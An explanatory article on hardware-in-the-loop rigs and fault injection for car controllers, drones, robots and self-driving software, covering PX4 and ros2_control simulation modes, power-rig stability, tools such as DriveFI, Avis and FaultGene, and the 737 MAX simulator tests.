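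In a modern petrol engine, a small motor opens the throttle, the flap that lets in air, and two sensors commonly report its angle. For example, one sensor's voltage might rise from 0.5 V to 4.5 V as the flap opens while the other's falls from 4.5 V to 0.5 V, so that the two always add up to 5 V. If the controller commands a change from 10% to 40% open, the first voltage should rise from 0.9 V to 2.1 V and the second should fall from 4.1 V to 2.9 V. A rig that records the command but changes neither voltage simulates a jammed throttle, and one that changes only one voltage simulates a broken sensor. Either fault may put the controller into its fallback mode.

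The plant model therefore has to calculate the flap's movement and generate both voltages. The calculation doesn't have to be very accurate to keep the controller in its normal mode. Haupt and colleagues advise modelling "as much as necessary and as little as possible", and say that the results for car electronics "just have to satisfy the ECU" (electronic control unit, the car industry's term for a controller).

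Passing the controller's checks is weak evidence of how the car will behave on the road. If the simulated flap opens in 50 ms and a real one with cold grease takes 150 ms, both may pass, though the engine would respond differently. Haupt and colleagues can accept this for cars because manufacturers always finish with tests in prototype vehicles. For satellites, which nobody can test in real conditions before launch, they describe rigs with as many real sensors and actuators as possible.

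### Messages from absent control units

A car's controllers also exchange messages over shared data cables called buses. An engine controller might normally receive the selected gear from the gearbox controller every 10 ms, and record a fault if no message arrives for 100 ms. On a bench with only the engine controller, the rig has to send these messages. Engineers call this *restbus simulation* because it simulates the rest of the bus.

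Repeating one stored message often won't work. Many messages include a counter that increases with each message and a checksum, a number calculated from the contents, so that the receiver can detect a frozen sender or corrupted data. The contents also have to agree with the rest of the rig. If the simulated crankshaft speed and gear correspond to 100 km/h while the simulated brake controller reports stationary wheels, the engine controller may record a fault. The rig therefore has to take the values from the plant model, which makes the restbus part of the closed loop.

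Manufacturers buy control units from different suppliers and have to make sure that they work together. A simulated unit sends what its specification requires, but a real one may not, so manufacturers also wanted to test several real units at once. Woermann, Klages and Theuerkauf (1996), in *CARTS*, presented a rig that engineers could adapt to a single controller or a network. Such rigs still seem to have been uncommon four years later, when Sienel, Ebinger and Sporl, in *A hardware-in-the-loop test environment for interconnected ECUs*, wrote that current test systems handled only one controller, and described a platform for the connected controllers of a commercial vehicle. Köhl, Lemp and Plöger (2003) reported on a rig at Opel for the new Vectra's comfort and passive-safety electronics, a network of controllers from several manufacturers.

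The largest rigs connect all of a car's controllers and simulate only the vehicle around them. Haupt and colleagues mention one whose plant model ran on 22 processor cores. Such a rig doesn't have to simulate messages from absent controllers, but it still has to supply the loads and sensor signals for each controller.

### Recording when a command arrived

A test log has to show what each command was and when the controller sent it. At 6,000 revolutions a minute, an engine's crankshaft turns 36 degrees every millisecond, so a rig that checked the outputs once per millisecond could log an ignition spark up to 36 degrees from where it occurred.

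Fuel injection has the same problem, because the controller sets the amount of fuel by how long it holds the injector open. If it commands 3.4 ms, a rig that samples once per millisecond will measure 3 or 4 ms, an error of −12% or +18%. The simulated engine then gets the wrong amount of fuel and produces the wrong torque, and the controller compensates for a fault that exists only on the rig. Rigs therefore have special input circuits that record when each pulse starts and ends, and at what crankshaft angle, while the plant model runs at a slower rate.

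The inputs and outputs also need a common clock. In the warehouse example, the rig might send "1.50 m" at 12.000 s and receive "brake" at 12.100 s, so the reaction time is 100 ms. If separate computers logged the scanner messages and the commands, and their clocks were 30 ms apart, the measured reaction time would be 70 or 130 ms. Haupt and colleagues list synchronous recording among the requirements for car tests. They also say that when a test needs precise timing, the test script should run on the same processor board as the plant model, not on the desktop computer beside it.

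### PX4: a drone that flies without its motors

Dummy loads replace the hardware that a controller drives but leave the controller's output electronics switched on. Robot software often stops the signal earlier, inside the program. For example, PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, can fly a simulated drone while running on the flight-controller board inside a real one, with the real motors still connected.

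Normally, PX4 calculates how fast each motor should turn, and driver software converts the result into *pulse-width modulation* (PWM), electrical pulses whose length sets the speed. PX4's *Hardware Simulation* describes two ways to use the board in a simulation. Setting `SYS_HITL` to 1 selects what PX4 calls hardware-in-the-loop, where a simulator on another computer calculates the physics and sends sensor data to the board. Setting it to 2 selects what PX4 calls simulation-in-hardware (SIH), where the board runs the physics model itself. SIH needs no second computer but cannot simulate cameras or lidar.

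In hardware-in-the-loop mode, PX4 doesn't start the real sensors and requires a module called `pwm_out_sim`. According to an older copy of the *Modules Reference*, this module takes the control commands, calculates a value for each motor and writes it to a message channel inside the software. The simulator can read the values there, but the module doesn't output them as electrical pulses.

A second barrier is the `lockdown` flag, which PX4's *ActuatorArmed (UORB message)* defines as true when the software forces the actuators off because of an emergency or a HIL test. MathWorks' *PX4 Hardware-in-the-Loop System Architecture* also describes the actuators as disabled in HIL mode.

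Both barriers are software, and users have tried to get past them for ordinary reasons. In the PX4 forum thread *HIL Simulation with Functional Motors / Actuators*, muhammad_jogja wanted to watch the real servos, the small motors that move a plane's control surfaces, during a simulated flight. One reply explained how to do this in firmware version 1.11.1. Its writer had disabled the single line of source code that sets `lockdown` during HIL tests, rebuilt the firmware and loaded it onto the board. The real servos then moved with the simulated plane.

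Another forum user, Gian, tried a command that is supposed to lift the lockdown without changing the code. The software printed "ACTUATORS ARE NOW LIVE IN HIL!", but the powered servos did not move. A message that the actuators are locked could also be wrong, so someone who wants to know whether a motor can move has to test the output or disconnect it.

In SIH mode, PX4 stops output signals at the PWM driver. PX4's *SIH on Flight Controller Hardware* says that the driver does not start automatically, for safety. The mode also assigns its outputs through separate settings that begin with `HIL_ACT_FUNC`, while the real outputs use settings such as `PWM_MAIN_FUNC`.

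A user can reconnect an output on purpose, for example to test a winch or gripper, with an entry in the real list and the command `pwm_out start`. PX4's example entry links the third main output to a switch on the radio control. The page warns users to remove the propellers before controlling throttle actuators this way, and recommends clearing old settings before the first simulation. If the real list still contained motor assignments from an earlier flight, starting the driver for the winch could presumably make the motors live as well.

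### What the cut leaves out of the test

The earlier the rig intercepts a command, the less of the real machine it tests. A car bench that measures current at the connector tests the controller's power electronics. PX4's simulated outputs leave out the PWM driver, the pins, the wires and the electronics in the motors.

In SIH mode, the simulated and real outputs have separate settings for reversing an actuator's direction, `HIL_ACT_REV` and `PWM_MAIN_REV`. If someone has reversed the wrong servo in the real settings, the simulated plane can fly correctly while the real one rolls left when the autopilot commands a roll to the right. A short check with the real servos moving and the propellers off would reveal the mistake.

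PX4's documentation is inconsistent about how much software the hardware modes test. *Hardware Simulation* says that running on the board exercises more of the flight code than simulating on a desktop computer. *Hardware in the Loop Simulation (HITL)* says that the desktop simulation executes more of the standard system code, because some core modules skip part of their normal work when started in HIL mode. The HITL page is probably right about those modules, since it gives a specific reason, but the other page may be right about the code closest to the hardware. The HITL page also warns that volunteers maintain this mode and that it may not work with current versions of PX4.

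PX4 has fallback behaviour too. A drone that loses radio control may start a failsafe action, and on a bench there may be no radio. The HITL page mentions a setting that disables this failsafe during simulation. Disabling it is easier than simulating a radio, but it leaves the failsafe untested, and the drone will fly without it unless someone restores the setting before a real flight.

### ros2_control: replacing the driver with a mirror

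Many robots run on ROS 2, an open-source collection of robot software, and use its ros2_control framework to connect controllers to motors. A description file for each robot names the driver, which ros2_control loads as a plugin. ros2_control's *Mock Components* explains how to name a mock component there instead:

`<plugin>mock_components/GenericSystem</plugin>`

The rest of the software can stay the same. When a controller commands a joint to a position of 1.0, the mock component reports that the joint is at 1.0. Commands don't reach the motors because the framework never loads the driver code that communicates with them. Putting the real driver's name back in that line reconnects the motors at the next start, if they still have power. A team might reasonably make the driver a start-up option, but if the real driver were the default, omitting one word from the start-up command would be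 enough to make the robot move.

The mock component works on any computer, so a test with it counts as hardware-in-the-loop only when the software runs on the robot's own controller. The documentation recommends it for checking the "piping" between programs, but it is a poor plant model because it reports that every command has succeeded perfectly.

Suppose a developer uses the mock component to test the warehouse robot and adds a small program to calculate the distance to the pallet from the reported speed. The controller takes 100 ms to react and then commands a speed of zero. The mock component immediately reports zero, so the robot appears to stop within 0.2 m. The pallet is 0.5 m ahead, so the test passes. The real robot, braking at 2 m/s², would hit the pallet at about 1.7 m/s.

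An option called `calculate_dynamics` makes the component derive some values from others. If the controller commands a speed v, the component works out the position x at each time step Δt:

x(next) = x + v · Δt

This gives the robot a changing position but no mass and no brakes, so the speed still drops to zero as soon as the controller commands it. Developers can connect a physics simulator in the same place to get realistic motion. ROS lists a plugin for the MuJoCo simulator, and the plugin's developers originally wrote it to simulate robot hardware at a NASA facility.

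The mock component can also reproduce the missing feedback that caused trouble on car benches. When `disable_commands` is on, it accepts commands but no longer copies them to the reported state. The documentation suggests using this to simulate a connection where nothing breaks but feedback suddenly stops. A joint that starts at 3.45 keeps reporting 3.45 whatever the controller commands, and a controller that checks for such errors should stop. Another option adds a constant offset to the reported state, so a joint commanded to 1.00 might report 1.02.

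### Keeping the path cut

In PX4's SIH mode, the PWM driver stays off until someone starts it, which is a sensible default. The plugin line in ros2_control has no comparable safe default and keeps whatever value someone last gave it.

Physical disconnection is easier to verify than either, and on a drone it often doesn't affect the test. An ordinary PWM wire only carries commands outward, so the board cannot detect that its motors are missing. Motor electronics that report their speed or current bring back the dummy-load problem, because unplugging them may trigger a fault.

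For satellites, Haupt and colleagues describe a more elaborate hardware safeguard, though they designed it to protect the satellite from the rig. Each connection module first tests itself by linking its eight outputs to its eight inputs, and connects its signals to the satellite only if the test succeeds. A *watchdog*, a circuit that checks whether another part is still working, then monitors communication between the modules and the simulation computer. If the computer crashes during a test, the watchdog should keep stray voltages away from flight hardware that is hard to replace.

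### Rigs that carry real power

*Review of Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* suggests the name "controller-in-the-loop" for the traditional rig, where only the controller is real. Such a rig becomes awkward when the controller and an electric motor form one unit. Filgerdamm, a dSPACE author, noted in 2009 that car makers were using more electric motors for steering, and that a traditional rig needed an extra mechanical test bench or simulated electrical loads to handle them.

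Engineers can test such a motor controller at several points. They can open it and read the weak signals that switch its power transistors, which keeps the currents tiny but leaves the transistors untested. They can include the transistors and connect an electronic load that draws current as the motor would. Or they can use the real motor and couple its shaft to a second motor that imitates the resistance of the steering. dSPACE offers equipment for testing electric-motor controllers "at signal and power levels".

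A *power rig*, which drives real motors or power converters, can reveal overheating, a sagging supply voltage or a transistor that switches too slowly. It also has much more energy to contain. The dummy load for the brake valve gave off 24 W, while an electric drive that takes 100 A at 400 V handles 40 kW. A wrong command to such a drive can burn a cable or break a shaft. Recording the command does not prevent this, so the rig needs fuses, covers and an independent emergency stop.

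### When the interface amplifies its own errors

Power rigs can also become unstable when the controller is working correctly, because of the delay between the simulated and real parts of the circuit.

Suppose a rig connects a real load to a simulated power supply. The simulated supply has a voltage Vs and an internal resistance Zs, and the real load has a resistance Zl. In an ordinary circuit, the voltage across the load would settle almost immediately at

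V = Vs · Zl / (Zs + Zl).

On the rig, an amplifier applies the calculated voltage to the load, and a sensor measures the current that the load draws. The simulation then uses this current to calculate the next voltage. If Vₙ is the voltage on one pass, the load draws Vₙ/Zl, and the next voltage is

Vₙ₊₁ = Vs − Zs · Vₙ/Zl.

The correct voltage V satisfies the same equation with V on both sides. Subtracting one from the other leaves the error eₙ = Vₙ − V:

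eₙ₊₁ = −(Zs/Zl) · eₙ

Each pass multiplies the error by Zs/Zl and reverses its sign. With Zs = 0.5 Ω and Zl = 2 Ω, the ratio is 0.25, so an error of 1 V shrinks to about 1 mV after five passes.

With Zs = 2 Ω and Zl = 1 Ω, the ratio is 2 and the error doubles with each pass. If the simulated supply is at 12 V, the correct voltage across the load is 4 V. If the amplifier starts at 5 V, the next values are 2 V, 8 V and −4 V. After ten passes, which take half a millisecond at 50 microseconds each, the calculated error exceeds 1,000 V. In practice the amplifier would reach its limit or a fuse would blow, possibly after the load had been damaged.

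A real 12 V supply with these two resistances would be stable. The oscillation comes from the rig, and an engineer who didn't know this could spend a long time looking for the cause in the controller. A faster computer doesn't stop it, because the ratio stays at 2 and the error doubles more often.

For resistances, the rig is stable only if Zs is smaller than Zl. Coils and capacitors complicate this because their opposition to current depends on frequency. A rig can also become unstable during a test. If the load in the first example drops from 2 Ω to 0.4 Ω, the ratio Zs/Zl rises from 0.25 to 1.25, and errors that had been shrinking begin to grow.

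One solution is to reverse the roles, so that the amplifier sets the current and the rig measures the voltage. Each pass then multiplies the size of the error by Zl/Zs. This ratio is 0.5 when Zs is 2 Ω and Zl is 1 Ω, so the loop is stable, but it is 4 when Zs is 0.5 Ω and Zl is 2 Ω, which makes the loop unstable. The engineer therefore has to choose the arrangement to suit the circuit.

Another is to smooth the signal, for example by applying the average of the old voltage and the newly calculated one. In the unstable case, half of the old error plus half of −2 times the old error is −0.5 times the old error, so the error halves in size on each pass. Smoothing also slows the rig's response to real changes in voltage. Engineers who built a power rig to study fast changes, such as the dip when a motor starts, may have to reproduce those changes less accurately to keep the rig stable.

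## Injecting faults: from broken wires to corrupted neural networks

Dummy loads and simulated messages stop a controller from detecting faults that exist only on the rig. Once these are working, engineers can begin *fault injection*, deliberately causing failures in a sensor, wire, message, processor or actuator, one at a time, to see how the controller responds. The code that handles failures rarely runs in ordinary service, so ordinary tests tend to miss its bugs.

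*Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) classified 215 bugs reported in PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source drone autopilot. Bugs that appeared only when a sensor failed made up 20% of the total but 40% of those that crashed a drone.

### Where the fault goes in

On the warehouse robot's bench, the simplest place to inject a fault is the wiring. A relay opens the brake valve's circuit, and the engineer checks that the controller records a broken wire and enters its fallback mode.

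Faults in bus messages take more care to inject. The rig can withhold a scanner message, delay it or change its contents. If it changes the distance but leaves the old checksum, the controller should reject the message, so the test covers only the checksum routine. To test how the controller responds to a wrong distance that it accepts, the rig has to recalculate the checksum or corrupt the sensor data before packing it into the message.

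Inside the processor, radiation or an electrical disturbance can flip a single bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Suppose the controller stores the distance to the pallet as 1,300 mm, which is 1024 + 256 + 16 + 4 in binary. Flipping the lowest bit gives 1,301 mm, which makes no difference. Flipping the bit worth 4,096 gives 5,396 mm, and the robot drives on as if the pallet were more than 5 m away.

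An engineer can also leave the controller and its inputs alone and change how the actuator responds. If the plant model decelerates the robot at only 1 m/s² when the controller commands braking, no message reports a fault, so the controller can detect it only from the robot not slowing as it should.

### Missing, frozen and late scans

Suppose the robot drives towards a pallet at 2 m/s, receives a scan every 10 ms and commands braking when the measured distance falls to 1.25 m. A software watchdog timer also stops the robot if no scan arrives for 50 ms. If the scanner's cable breaks with the pallet 3 m away, the robot travels 0.1 m before the timer runs out, brakes over another metre and stops about 1.9 m from the pallet.

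Now suppose the scanner freezes and keeps sending "3.00 m". The messages arrive on time, so the timer never runs out, and the robot hits the pallet at full speed 1.5 seconds later. A message counter helps only if the whole scanner has frozen. If only the measuring part has frozen, the communication part may keep advancing the counter and calculating correct checksums for an outdated reading.

*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch, 2025) gives formulas for the usual ways to corrupt a signal, where h(t) is the correct reading and f(t) is the faulty one. The last column applies them to the robot's distance reading when the pallet is really 2.00 m away.

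| Fault | Formula | What the controller receives |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | f(t) = g · h(t) | 3.00 m, if g = 1.5 |
| Offset | f(t) = h(t) + b | 2.50 m, if b = 0.5 m |
| Stuck-at | f(t) = b | 3.00 m, if b = 3.00 m |
| Delay | f(t) = h(t − τ) | 3.00 m, if τ = 0.5 s |
| Noise | f(t) = h(t) + n(t) | 1.94 m, then perhaps 2.03 m |
| Drift | f(t) = h(t) + d(t) | 2.10 m, with an error that slowly grows |
| Spike | f(t) = h(t) + s(t) | 0.20 m for a single scan |
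| Packet loss | h(t) with probability p, otherwise nothing | 2.00 m or no message |

The gain, stuck-at and delay faults all produce a reading of 3.00 m at this moment, but they need different defences. A controller can compare the scans with its wheel speed, since at 2 m/s the distance should shrink by 2 cm per scan. A stuck reading doesn't shrink and a reading with the gain fault shrinks by 3 cm, so this check catches both. A delayed reading shrinks by exactly 2 cm and passes. When it falls to 1.25 m, the pallet is 25 cm away, and the robot hits it at about 1.9 m/s. To catch this fault, the controller needs the time at which the scanner took each measurement.

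Identical readings are another clue to a frozen sensor, because real measurements jitter a little. In *ROS Help Desk*, Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana (2025) routed a simulated robot's lidar and camera messages through an extra program that dropped, delayed or corrupted them. They then asked ROSA, an existing assistant based on a language model, whether anything was wrong with the data. ROSA detected the corrupted messages because their values repeated, but it missed the dropped and delayed ones, which a simple timer might have caught. The researchers acknowledge that the corruption was simplistic and that subtler kinds would need more analysis. Identical readings can also be normal, for example when a scanner faces an empty aisle and every beam returns its maximum range.

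### Golden runs and trigger times

A fault test starts with a *golden run*, a baseline run of the same test without the fault. The engineer then chooses the fault, when it starts and how long it lasts, repeats the run with the fault, and compares the results.

When a fault starts can decide its outcome. If the scanner freezes for half a second when the pallet is 3.00 m away, it recovers at 2.00 m, and the robot brakes normally and stops 5 cm short. If the same freeze starts at 1.30 m, the scanner recovers when the pallet is 30 cm away, and the robot hits it at about 1.9 m/s. Abboush and colleagues saw a similar difference on a car rig with a real control unit when they delayed the accelerator pedal signal throughout a simulated drive. The system tolerated the delay for the first 120 seconds, but between 175 and 375 seconds the engine speed deviated unacceptably from the golden run.

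Comparing runs is also hard because a closed loop with real hardware never repeats exactly. If the robot stops between 3 and 7 cm from the pallet in twenty golden runs, a faulty run that stops at 6 cm shows no effect of the fault, but one that stops at 1 cm probably does. Engineers therefore need enough golden runs to know how much the results vary without a fault.

A simple way to cover more cases is to test every combination on a grid. In *Scenario Execution for Robotics*, Pasch, Mirus and colleagues (2024) did this with a simulated wheeled robot, using eight levels of lidar noise and eight percentages of missing lidar points. Their software generated all 64 combinations from one test description, and the robot's estimate of its own position got worse as the faults increased. Adding eight starting times would have raised the number of runs to 512, and adding eight durations as well would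 have raised it to 4,096. Self-driving cars have many more places where something can fail.

### AVFI and Kayotee

AVFI is a tool for injecting faults into a simulated self-driving car. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used it on a neural network that had learned to drive by imitation and turned camera images directly into driving commands. The tool can corrupt sensor data, flip bits in hardware, and delay, drop or reorder messages. It can also add noise to the network's *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training that determine its output. The older rigs had no equivalent of this last fault, because a hand-written brake routine has no weights.

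AVFI measures the effects of faults by the number of traffic violations per kilometre and the time between a fault and the violation it leads to. Violations increased significantly when the team delayed the network's commands by up to 30 frames, or 2 seconds at the simulation's 15 frames a second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 28 m in that time, so the increase is hardly surprising, although the paper calls the delay "a mere 2 s". The results are preliminary, and the paper doesn't give the number of injections.

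*Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019), from the same university group and the chip maker NVIDIA, traces an error through the software. It can inject the error into the registers, which hold the numbers the processor is working on, into the variables that software modules pass to each other, or into the final steering, throttle and brake commands. If all monitored values stay within the range of the golden runs, the fault counts as *masked*. If the software crashes or hangs, the fault is at least easy to detect. *Silent data corruption* is more troublesome because the software keeps running with wrong values, which may or may not affect the braking.

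Like the frozen scanner, silent corruption sets off no alarm. It would be useful to know how often this corruption occurs in commercial driving software, but Kayotee's developers tested the tool on NVIDIA's proprietary system and published no numerical results.

### DriveFI: searching for the dangerous moment

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested their next tool, DriveFI, on NVIDIA's driving software and on Apollo, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu. They first injected random faults, including 2,400 injections that flipped bits in the graphics processor running NVIDIA's software. About 1.9% of these silently corrupted the driving commands and 7.35% made the software crash or hang, but none put the car in danger.

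The paper gives several reasons. The software recalculates its commands many times a second, so a wrong value soon disappears. Filters smooth out sudden jumps, and most of the time there is nothing close enough to hit. The team didn't count the crashes and hangs as dangerous because it expected a backup system to take over. That is reasonable for a random hardware fault, but not for a software error that the backup shares, as happened on Ariane 501.

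DriveFI looks for moments when one wrong value would matter. It uses a quantity called the *safety potential*:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. For the warehouse robot with a pallet 1.5 m ahead, δ = 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 m. If a corrupted command accelerates the robot to 2.4 m/s, it needs 0.24 + 1.44 = 1.68 m to stop, and δ falls to −0.18 m. With the pallet 5 m away, δ would be 3.32 m, and the same fault would be harmless.

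A fault is critical if δ is positive in the golden run and zero or negative after the injection. Running every possible fault through the full simulator would take too long, so DriveFI first makes quick predictions with a *Bayesian network*, a statistical model of how each variable depends on others. DriveFI trains the network on fault-free runs and runs with random faults. For each frame of the golden run, it replaces one variable with a faulty value, predicts the car's speed and direction one step later, and calculates δ. It then simulates only the faults that it predicts to be critical.

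The search on Apollo covered 41 types of fault, such as full throttle or an obstacle disappearing from the software's records. In under four hours it found 561 critical faults across three driving scenarios, and 460 of them (82%) led to a hazard when the team simulated them. They were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames. Many of these frames came just after the software first registered a pedestrian, or just as the car began to brake. About 95% of the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian.

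The paper claims a speed-up of 3,690 times, because simulating 98,400 possible faults at nine minutes each would have taken 615 days. The 615 days cover one scenario, while the 561 faults come from three. The claimed speed-up also leaves out the 54 hours that the team spent simulating the selected faults. With both corrections, the search is about 760 times faster than an exhaustive one, which still reduces five years of simulation to two and a half days.

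The contrast with random testing is less clear-cut. The paper reports that 5,000 random injections produced no hazards. If the team had drawn them all from the list it used for the search, about eight should have been hazardous, since 460 of the 295,200 faults on that list were. But many of the random injections were bit flips in NVIDIA's software, so the comparison is partly between different faults in different systems. Nobody ran the exhaustive search, so the number of critical faults that DriveFI missed is unknown.

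All three tools tested driving software on ordinary computers, so these were software-in-the-loop tests. Even NVIDIA's software ran on a development computer instead of the one NVIDIA built for cars.

### Avis: failing sensors when the flight mode changes

Taylor and colleagues used a different rule to search drone autopilots for bugs. They had noticed that developers often write failure handling for one *operating mode*, such as take-off, landing or flying to a waypoint, and that it goes wrong in another. In one of their examples, a drone's inertial sensors fail at the end of a landing, less than 2 m above the ground. ArduPilot detects the failure and tries to fly home by GPS, which is safe at normal heights. But GPS measures height too imprecisely for a manoeuvre this close to the ground, so the drone crashes, whereas finishing the landing would have been safer.

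Trial and error would be unlikely to find this, because a drone with seven sensors has 2⁷ − 1 = 127 combinations of failed sensors, and with a thousand readings a second that makes 127,000 possible injections for each second of flight. Avis first flies the mission without faults and records when the mode changes. It then repeats the mission with sensors failing at those moments, and later tests the times in between. If one failed sensor causes a problem, Avis doesn't add further failures at the same moment. It also treats backup sensors of the same type as interchangeable, which cuts the combinations for three compasses to five.

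Some failures are obvious, because the drone hits something or the software stops. To recognise a drone that merely goes astray, Avis compares its position, acceleration and mode with those in several golden runs. It combines the differences into a single distance d and finds τ, the largest distance between any two golden runs at the same moment. A faulty run F counts as astray at time t if

d(F, Gᵢ) > τ for every golden run Gᵢ.

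A drone that enters a safe mode, such as returning to its launch point, may leave the planned route but must make progress home.

The team gave Avis two hours for each of two simulated missions. Avis found ten previously unknown bugs in the current versions of ArduPilot and PX4, two of which the developers had confirmed when the paper appeared. The team also put five known bugs back into the code. Avis found all five, while the team's own version of DriveFI's method found none. Avis also found unsafe conditions 2.4 times as efficiently as that version. The difference probably has more to do with drones than with which search is better in general, since DriveFI's method was developed for cars, where danger depends largely on the distance to other road users.

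Avis injects only what the paper calls clean failures, in which a sensor stops, the driver software reports this, and the sensor never recovers. Its search would therefore miss the frozen scanner. Avis would also miss late reactions caused by a slow processor, because the simulator advances in 1 ms steps in time with the autopilot software.

### PX4's failure commands

PX4 now has its own commands for causing failures. Its documentation page *System Failure Injection* gives the form as `failure <component> <type>`. For example, `failure gps off` stops the GPS data and `failure gps ok` restores it. Components include gyroscopes, compasses, airspeed sensors, batteries, motors and the radio-control signal. Other types include `stuck` for a frozen value, `garbage` for random noise, `wrong` for values that are false but look plausible, and `slow`, `delayed` and `intermittent`.

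The list includes much more than clean failures, but PX4 doesn't support every combination, and support differs between simulators and real vehicles. If a combination is unsupported, the command returns a message to that effect. An automated test should check for this message, because otherwise a flight without a fault will look like one in which the autopilot withstood a fault.

The commands are off by default, and users have to enable them with the setting `SYS_FAILURE_EN`, which is sensible because stopping a motor during a real flight could bring the drone down. The commands also let users simulate losing the radio link without switching off the transmitter, which is better than disabling the failsafe for the simulation.

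### FaultGene: dropped frames on a real computer

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) injects faults in a hardware-in-the-loop rig. A desktop computer runs CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and sends either six low-resolution or three higher-resolution camera streams over Ethernet at ten frames a second. The driving software runs on an NVIDIA Jetson Xavier or Orin, small computers made for robots and vehicles, and returns commands 100 times a second.

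The rig can delay pictures, and the software treats those that arrive too late as dropped. The rig can also misstate where a camera is mounted, as if someone had knocked it out of position, and flip bits in the registers of the main and graphics processors.

In hand-built tests of a system with separate perception, planning and control modules, the effect of dropped frames depended heavily on the manoeuvre. The car completed 97.08% of its overtaking missions with 1% of frames dropped, 87.50% with 2%, 73.75% with 5% and 54.58% with 10%. Even with 10% dropped, it still completed 94.16% of missions that involved following another vehicle and 88.75% of those that involved turning through a large curve. A car that follows another can often manage with a frame that is a tenth of a second old, but overtaking requires the software to track several moving vehicles from one frame to the next.

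Losing 10% of frames may also be worse than it sounds. If each of six cameras dropped frames independently, at least one picture would be missing 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶), leaving the software with an incomplete view of its surroundings.

Bit flips did the most harm in the control module, whose commands go straight to the simulated steering or brakes, and the least in perception. This fits the results from DriveFI, where combining sensors and tracking objects over time compensated for many perception errors.

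### Letting a language model write the tests

Yuan and Kurdahi mainly wanted to reduce the work of preparing such tests. Their generator is a language model that takes a driving scenario and a description of a fault, and rewrites the scenario's program to include the fault. They trained it on 600 combinations of scenario and fault and tested it on 200 others. For the system with separate modules, 96% of the generated programs compiled and 93% of those ran successfully, so roughly one in ten failed to compile or run.

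The generated tests ranked the manoeuvres in the same order as the hand-built ones, with overtaking the most sensitive to dropped frames, but the success rates differed. For overtaking, the generated tests gave 94.83% with 1% of frames dropped and 62.33% with 10% dropped, while the hand-built tests gave 97.08% and 54.58%. Yuan and Kurdahi say they aimed to preserve the pattern, not the exact values. The pattern is enough to find the weakest manoeuvre, but if a manufacturer required 60% success with 10% of frames dropped, the car would pass the generated test and fail the hand-built one.

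The choice of training examples also limits what the tests can show. The researchers kept a generated scenario only if the fault visibly degraded the driving. Otherwise they asked the model to correct the scenario, sometimes by making the fault more severe. This is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but a generator trained this way may favour damaging faults, so its tests are a poor guide to how often a real fault would be harmless.

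The reported 72-fold saving in preparation time is an estimate, based on 12 hours to prepare each type of fault by hand and 10 minutes with the generator. The rig still has to run every test in real time, so for 1,000 runs with 20 types of fault, the estimated total falls from 440 hours to about 203, a saving of a little over half. These figures leave out the hand-built tests that the team needed for training. The generator also writes tests without accounting for timing, although timing is one of the main reasons to use a real Jetson board. Yuan and Kurdahi measure timing effects only afterwards.

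In 2025, Abboush and colleagues gave language models the narrower task of choosing which of five sensors a test should disturb. The models worked from safety requirements written in ordinary English, for example that the car must keep a safe distance when its speed data is uncertain. The best model, GPT-4o, achieved an F1 score of 97.5%, which falls when a model misses a sensor or picks an unnecessary one. A smaller model, phi-4, reached 96.6% but scored zero when its instructions included eight examples, because the text was too long for it to process at once.

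Choosing the sensor is probably the easiest part, since the requirement often more or less names it. A test engineer still set the time of the fault, and the pedal test showed how much timing can matter. The generator in *FaultGene* writes the whole scenario, but its user also has to specify when the fault starts and how severe it is. DriveFI and Avis search for the dangerous moment automatically, without a language model, but only among the kinds of fault their developers gave them.

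### The 737 MAX: the effect without its cause

Most of these methods reproduce a fault's effect on one signal, but a real fault often disturbs several parts of the system at once. If the warehouse robot's wheel sensor fails, the brake routine, the navigation software and the driver's display may all receive the wrong speed. An engineer who corrupts the value only inside the brake routine leaves the other two working normally.

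Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX had a gap of this kind. A function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It activated when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large. On each flight, MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure this angle. False readings from such a sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on two airliners, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

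Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would handle MCAS activating when it shouldn't. It produced the fault by moving the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it. It didn't simulate the failures that could cause the activation, such as a false high reading from the angle-of-attack sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined these tests in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019).

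On the real aircraft, a false reading activated MCAS and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the pilot's control column to warn of a stall. It could also bring up alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The simulator tests included none of these warnings, so the pilots only had to deal with a stabiliser moving on its own. The crews of the two airliners had to notice that movement amid several other warnings, some of which called for their own procedures.

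Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it immediately. The Board found that the crews reacted differently, and recommended that such assessments consider all the alerts and indications that a failure could produce. Injecting the false sensor reading might have exposed the problem, but test pilots who expect a fault may handle it better than an airline crew taken by surprise.

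Engineers who inject only the effect don't need to know every possible cause. Moving the stabiliser directly also covers a faulty motor or a software error that nobody has thought of. But it tests only the effect those causes share. To test a cause's other effects as well, engineers have to inject the fault where it would really begin, with every system that uses the signal connected to the rig or realistically simulated.

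The software tools have the same limitation. DriveFI imitates a hardware fault by changing a single variable, while a real fault could corrupt several or slow the whole computer down. The rig in *FaultGene* drops camera frames without disturbing anything else, but if an overloaded network in the car were the cause, the brake commands might also arrive late.

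## Self-driving software on recorded drives and in shadow mode

FaultGene and similar tools test driving software in simulated streets. Developers of self-driving cars built up large archives of real drives during the 2010s, so they could also test the software on recordings. In *log replay*, a computer feeds the software recorded camera images, laser scans and speed readings in their original order and stores the commands or planned paths the software produces. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe two advantages of this method in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* The sensor data is real, so there is no gap between simulated and real images, and the recordings include complicated traffic that is hard to simulate faithfully.

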